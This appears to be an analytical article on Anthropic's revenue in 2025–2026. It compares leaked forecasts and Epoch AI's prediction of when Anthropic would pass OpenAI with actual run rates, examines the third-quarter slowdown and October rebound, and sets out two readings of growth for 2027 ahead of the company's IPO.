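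All of these forecasts became public through leaks. The February 2025 figures come from Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027* (2025), and the October targets come from Reuters' *Anthropic aims to nearly triple annualized revenue in 2026, sources say* (2025). The Information reported the $70 billion forecast, and TipRanks reported the figures for the two years before it. The January forecast comes from Muppidi's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%*.

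The forecasts fell further short of revenue over time. Revenue in 2025 was 15% above the optimistic case. If sales stay at October's pace through December, Anthropic will book about $54 billion in 2026. That is three times its highest January forecast for the year and almost exactly what it expected to book in 2027.

Forecasts for the current quarter were much better. By May, Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and the actual results were $11.6 billion and $974 million. Anthropic also warned investors that it might not stay profitable in later quarters because payments for compute were coming due, and it made an operating loss in the third quarter.

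Anthropic had reason to forecast cautiously, both because it risked ordering too much compute and because a company raising money would rather beat its forecasts than miss them. However, a forecast that is too low by a factor of three is not very useful.

### Epoch AI's forecast of when Anthropic would pass OpenAI

In early 2026 Epoch AI tried something simpler. It took each company's run rates since the first $1 billion, fitted a constant growth rate to them and extended the two lines until they met. Anthropic had been growing by a factor of 10 a year (with a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 12) and OpenAI by a factor of 3.4. The time until two such lines meet is

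**years = ln (OpenAI's run rate ÷ Anthropic's run rate) ÷ ln (Anthropic's yearly growth factor ÷ OpenAI's)**

OpenAI's revenue was roughly twice Anthropic's at the start of 2026, so Anthropic would catch up in 0.693 ÷ 1.079, or about 0.64 years. Epoch AI itself estimated that the two would be level in August 2026, at about $43 billion each, with an interval from February 2026 to April 2027.

If Anthropic grew steadily from $19 billion in early March to $30 billion on April 6, the lines probably met in late March, at about $25 billion. Subtracting cloud companies' fees from Anthropic's revenue would make the date about a week later. Epoch AI's forecast was therefore about five months too late, though the date fell within its forecast interval.

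Epoch AI had worried that extrapolation might overestimate revenue. Its newsletter called the method "an aggressive way to forecast revenues", since growth this fast often slows as companies get bigger. Both companies also expected to grow more slowly than their trends. OpenAI reportedly budgeted for revenue to grow by a factor of 2.2 in 2026, and Anthropic by a factor of 4 at most. At those rates, the formula gives a date of early 2027.

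Epoch AI also found weak evidence that Anthropic's revenue growth had already slowed to a factor of 7 a year since July 2025, which would have moved the date it caught up with OpenAI to December 2026. One reader of the newsletter doubted even that date, writing that Anthropic would "be lucky to reach parity" by the end of the year because OpenAI's new coding model would win customers back.

Dario Amodei made a better forecast in December 2025, when he said that "maybe even the most likely world" was one in which Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's within a year. That happened in less than four months, and Fortune (2026) later called his remark prophetic.

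Forecasts that growth would slow in 2026 were wrong for about the first five months of the year and correct afterward. They relied on the fact that big companies grow more slowly than small ones, which gave forecasters no way to tell when the slowdown would come. In August, with newer data, You and Bye did much better. They pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run rate had nearly doubled in the first quarter but had then taken about four months to double again. They published this about two months before anyone reported Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

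### How much growth slowed

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue grew 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026). The figure came out on October 14, after a private meeting between Anthropic's executives and investors. The prospectus later put third-quarter growth at 47%, down from 144% in the second quarter.

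Those two percentages make the slowdown look more sudden than it was. Growth in booked revenue compares average sales in one quarter with the average in the quarter before, so it shows changes late. The run rate at the start and end of each quarter shows the timing better, although most of these run rates have to be estimated from figures published before and after those dates.

| Quarter of 2026 | Growth in booked revenue | Growth in the run rate during the quarter (estimated) |
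|---|---|---|
| January–March | 132% | about 200% |
| April–June | 144% | about 105% |
| July–September | 47% | about 25% |

On this measure, growth peaked in the first quarter and fell in the second. About half of the third quarter's 47% growth came from sales increases during the spring. If sales had stopped growing on June 30, revenue would still have been about 24% higher in the third quarter than in the second.

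Even after the slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of Epoch AI's trend. Its run rate was $81 billion on October 31, and it would have been $61 billion if it had grown tenfold a year from $9 billion. But the lead is shrinking. At the average pace since July, the run rate will be about $94 billion at the end of December, compared with $90 billion on the trend.

### What the prospectus blames and what commentators blame

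Discounts and lower prices on new models were one of the things that held revenue back, reducing it by roughly $600 million, according to the prospectus. Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may have forced Anthropic to charge less.

If Anthropic had sold the same amount of Claude without the price cuts, its revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%. Growth fell by 97 percentage points between the two quarters, so the cuts account for only about five of those points. Their true effect could be even smaller, because some customers presumably used more Claude once it was cheaper, or would have left if prices had stayed the same.

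The other explanations come from commentators, mainly Mowshowitz, who blames disappointing Opus releases and stronger rivals. This is only his impression, but OpenAI's sales provide a rough check. They should have slowed too if businesses had bought all the AI they needed, but not if Anthropic's customers were moving to OpenAI.

OpenAI's growth didn't slow. Its run rate rose 25%, from about $40 billion in August to about $50 billion by early October, while Anthropic's rose 9%, from $65 billion at the end of July to about $71 billion at the end of September. That favors the rival-models explanation but is far from conclusive, because OpenAI sells much more to consumers and its figures are shaky. The *Financial Times* had put OpenAI's run rate at about $68 billion before correcting a miscalculation, according to Wheatley, and the correction lowered the Nasdaq stock index by 1.25%.

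Mowshowitz also connects the slow quarter with data retention, meaning how long Anthropic keeps the text that customers send to a model. The prospectus discusses this problem for Claude Fable, the company's strongest widely available model, but doesn't link it to the slowdown. A hospital or law firm may be unable to use a model whose supplier stores its records. Some of these customers could have used Opus instead, so the terms probably slowed Fable's growth somewhat without causing Anthropic to lose whole accounts.

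A summer dip in Claude use doesn't explain the slowdown well. The run rate for July 31 covers July 4 to 31, when many office workers are on vacation, and the one for September 30 covers September 3 to 30, when most are back. A summer dip should therefore have made growth between those two dates look unusually fast, but it was the slowest in the series. The previous summer doesn't support this explanation either, since booked revenue grew 76% in the third quarter of 2025 and 48% in the fourth.

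Scarce compute is also a poor explanation for the third quarter, because Anthropic's spending on compute grew much faster than its sales.

Investors worry most that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. Williams writes that it may be, and calls the slow third quarter the biggest open question about Anthropic's finances. OpenAI's growth is evidence that demand for AI in general is not nearing saturation, but demand could still be close to it among the customers who adopted Claude first, such as software companies whose programmers all have it already.

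 Stronger competition was probably the main cause, with price cuts a distant second.

### Whether October was a recovery

Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in October, from about $71 billion to about $81 billion, after rising about 4.5% a month in August and September. Ehsan, who calculated the September figure, warns that the jump may not last.

Under Anthropic's formula, a $10 billion rise requires four-week consumption fees to be about $770 million, or 18%, higher than in September's window. One customer's unusual project is unlikely to have produced that. Anthropic's five largest customers together paid roughly $1.1 billion per four weeks in the third quarter, so to produce the increase alone, they would have had to raise their spending by about 70% at once. A broader increase is more plausible, so October looks more like a recovery than a fluke. But it is one month, and the September figure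 is an outsider's estimate. If September's true figure was $75 billion, October's growth was an unremarkable 8%.

Fourth-quarter revenue will help to settle this. The estimates below start from the same run rates.

| After October | Fourth-quarter revenue | Growth on the third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October's extra sales were a one-off, and the rest stay at September's pace | about $19 billion | 10% |
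| Sales stay at October's pace | about $20 billion | 20% |
| Sales keep growing 14% a month | about $23 billion | 38% |

Mowshowitz predicted in late October, before the new run rate came out, that growth would speed up again in the fourth quarter. He may prove right about monthly sales even if headlines report another slowdown, because booked revenue would grow less than 47% in all three cases.

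In April, The Information ran an article on how Anthropic could reach a run rate of $100 billion by the end of the year. To get there from $81 billion, the run rate has to grow fast enough to double in about 200 days. It grew faster than that in October but slower on average since July.

### Two readings of the growth, and what they predict for 2027

You and Bye offer two interpretations of the surge in early 2026. The first is that it was a single jump, set off by better coding agents, and that growth will slow once most of the likely buyers have them. OpenAI's growth slowed in this way after ChatGPT's launch, from more than tenfold in 2023 to threefold in 2024.

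The other interpretation is that the surge was one of a series. The use of a new technology often follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. If each big improvement in the models opens a new market, a new S-curve starts before the last one has flattened, and total revenue keeps climbing. You and Bye suggest that the next S-curve might start when models can complete large projects or automate office work well beyond coding.

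They give no 2027 forecast for either reading, but they describe a maturing industry as one where yearly growth falls from a factor of 3 to 2, then to 50%, then to 20–30%. Suppose Anthropic's run rate is about $94 billion at the end of 2026. If there was only one jump and growth slows to between 50% and a factor of 2, the run rate would be about $140 billion to $190 billion at the end of 2027. If further jumps keep it growing threefold, it would be about $280 billion.

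With revenue of $140 billion a year, Anthropic would still fall short of the roughly $176 billion a year it needs from late 2027 to break even on the compute capacity it has already ordered.

Total revenue for 2027 may not be enough to tell the two readings apart, though. OpenAI still tripled its revenue in the year after ChatGPT's jump, so Anthropic could triple its revenue in 2027 without a new jump. The timing of growth would be more informative. Growth should slow fairly steadily after a single jump, while a series of jumps should produce new bursts of growth soon after models gain new abilities. The slow summer fits both readings, because growth would also slow between bursts.

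Rijo quotes a new passage in the prospectus's November 2 amendment that hints improvements could come faster. It says Anthropic "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in the company's safety policy that concerns AI speeding up AI research. Faster research would favor the second reading, but only if it leads to models that customers will pay more for, and rivals may speed up too.

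On either reading, growth can't continue at this pace for very long. If the two companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, according to a calculation that You and Bye call "very naive" and don't offer as a forecast. Either growth will slow before then, or AI will have changed the whole economy.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply, and gives no forecast. The warning is surely correct, but companies routinely include such warnings for legal protection, and this one gives little indication of when growth will slow. Google's revenue more than tripled in the three years after it gave a similar warning.

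Investors bet on much more growth. Anthropic went public on November 19 at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had expected earlier that month, and its first-day closing price valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, or about 22 times its October run rate, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares fell below $83 within a week, as Terrats (2026) reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, but by December 4 they were about 45% above that price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).
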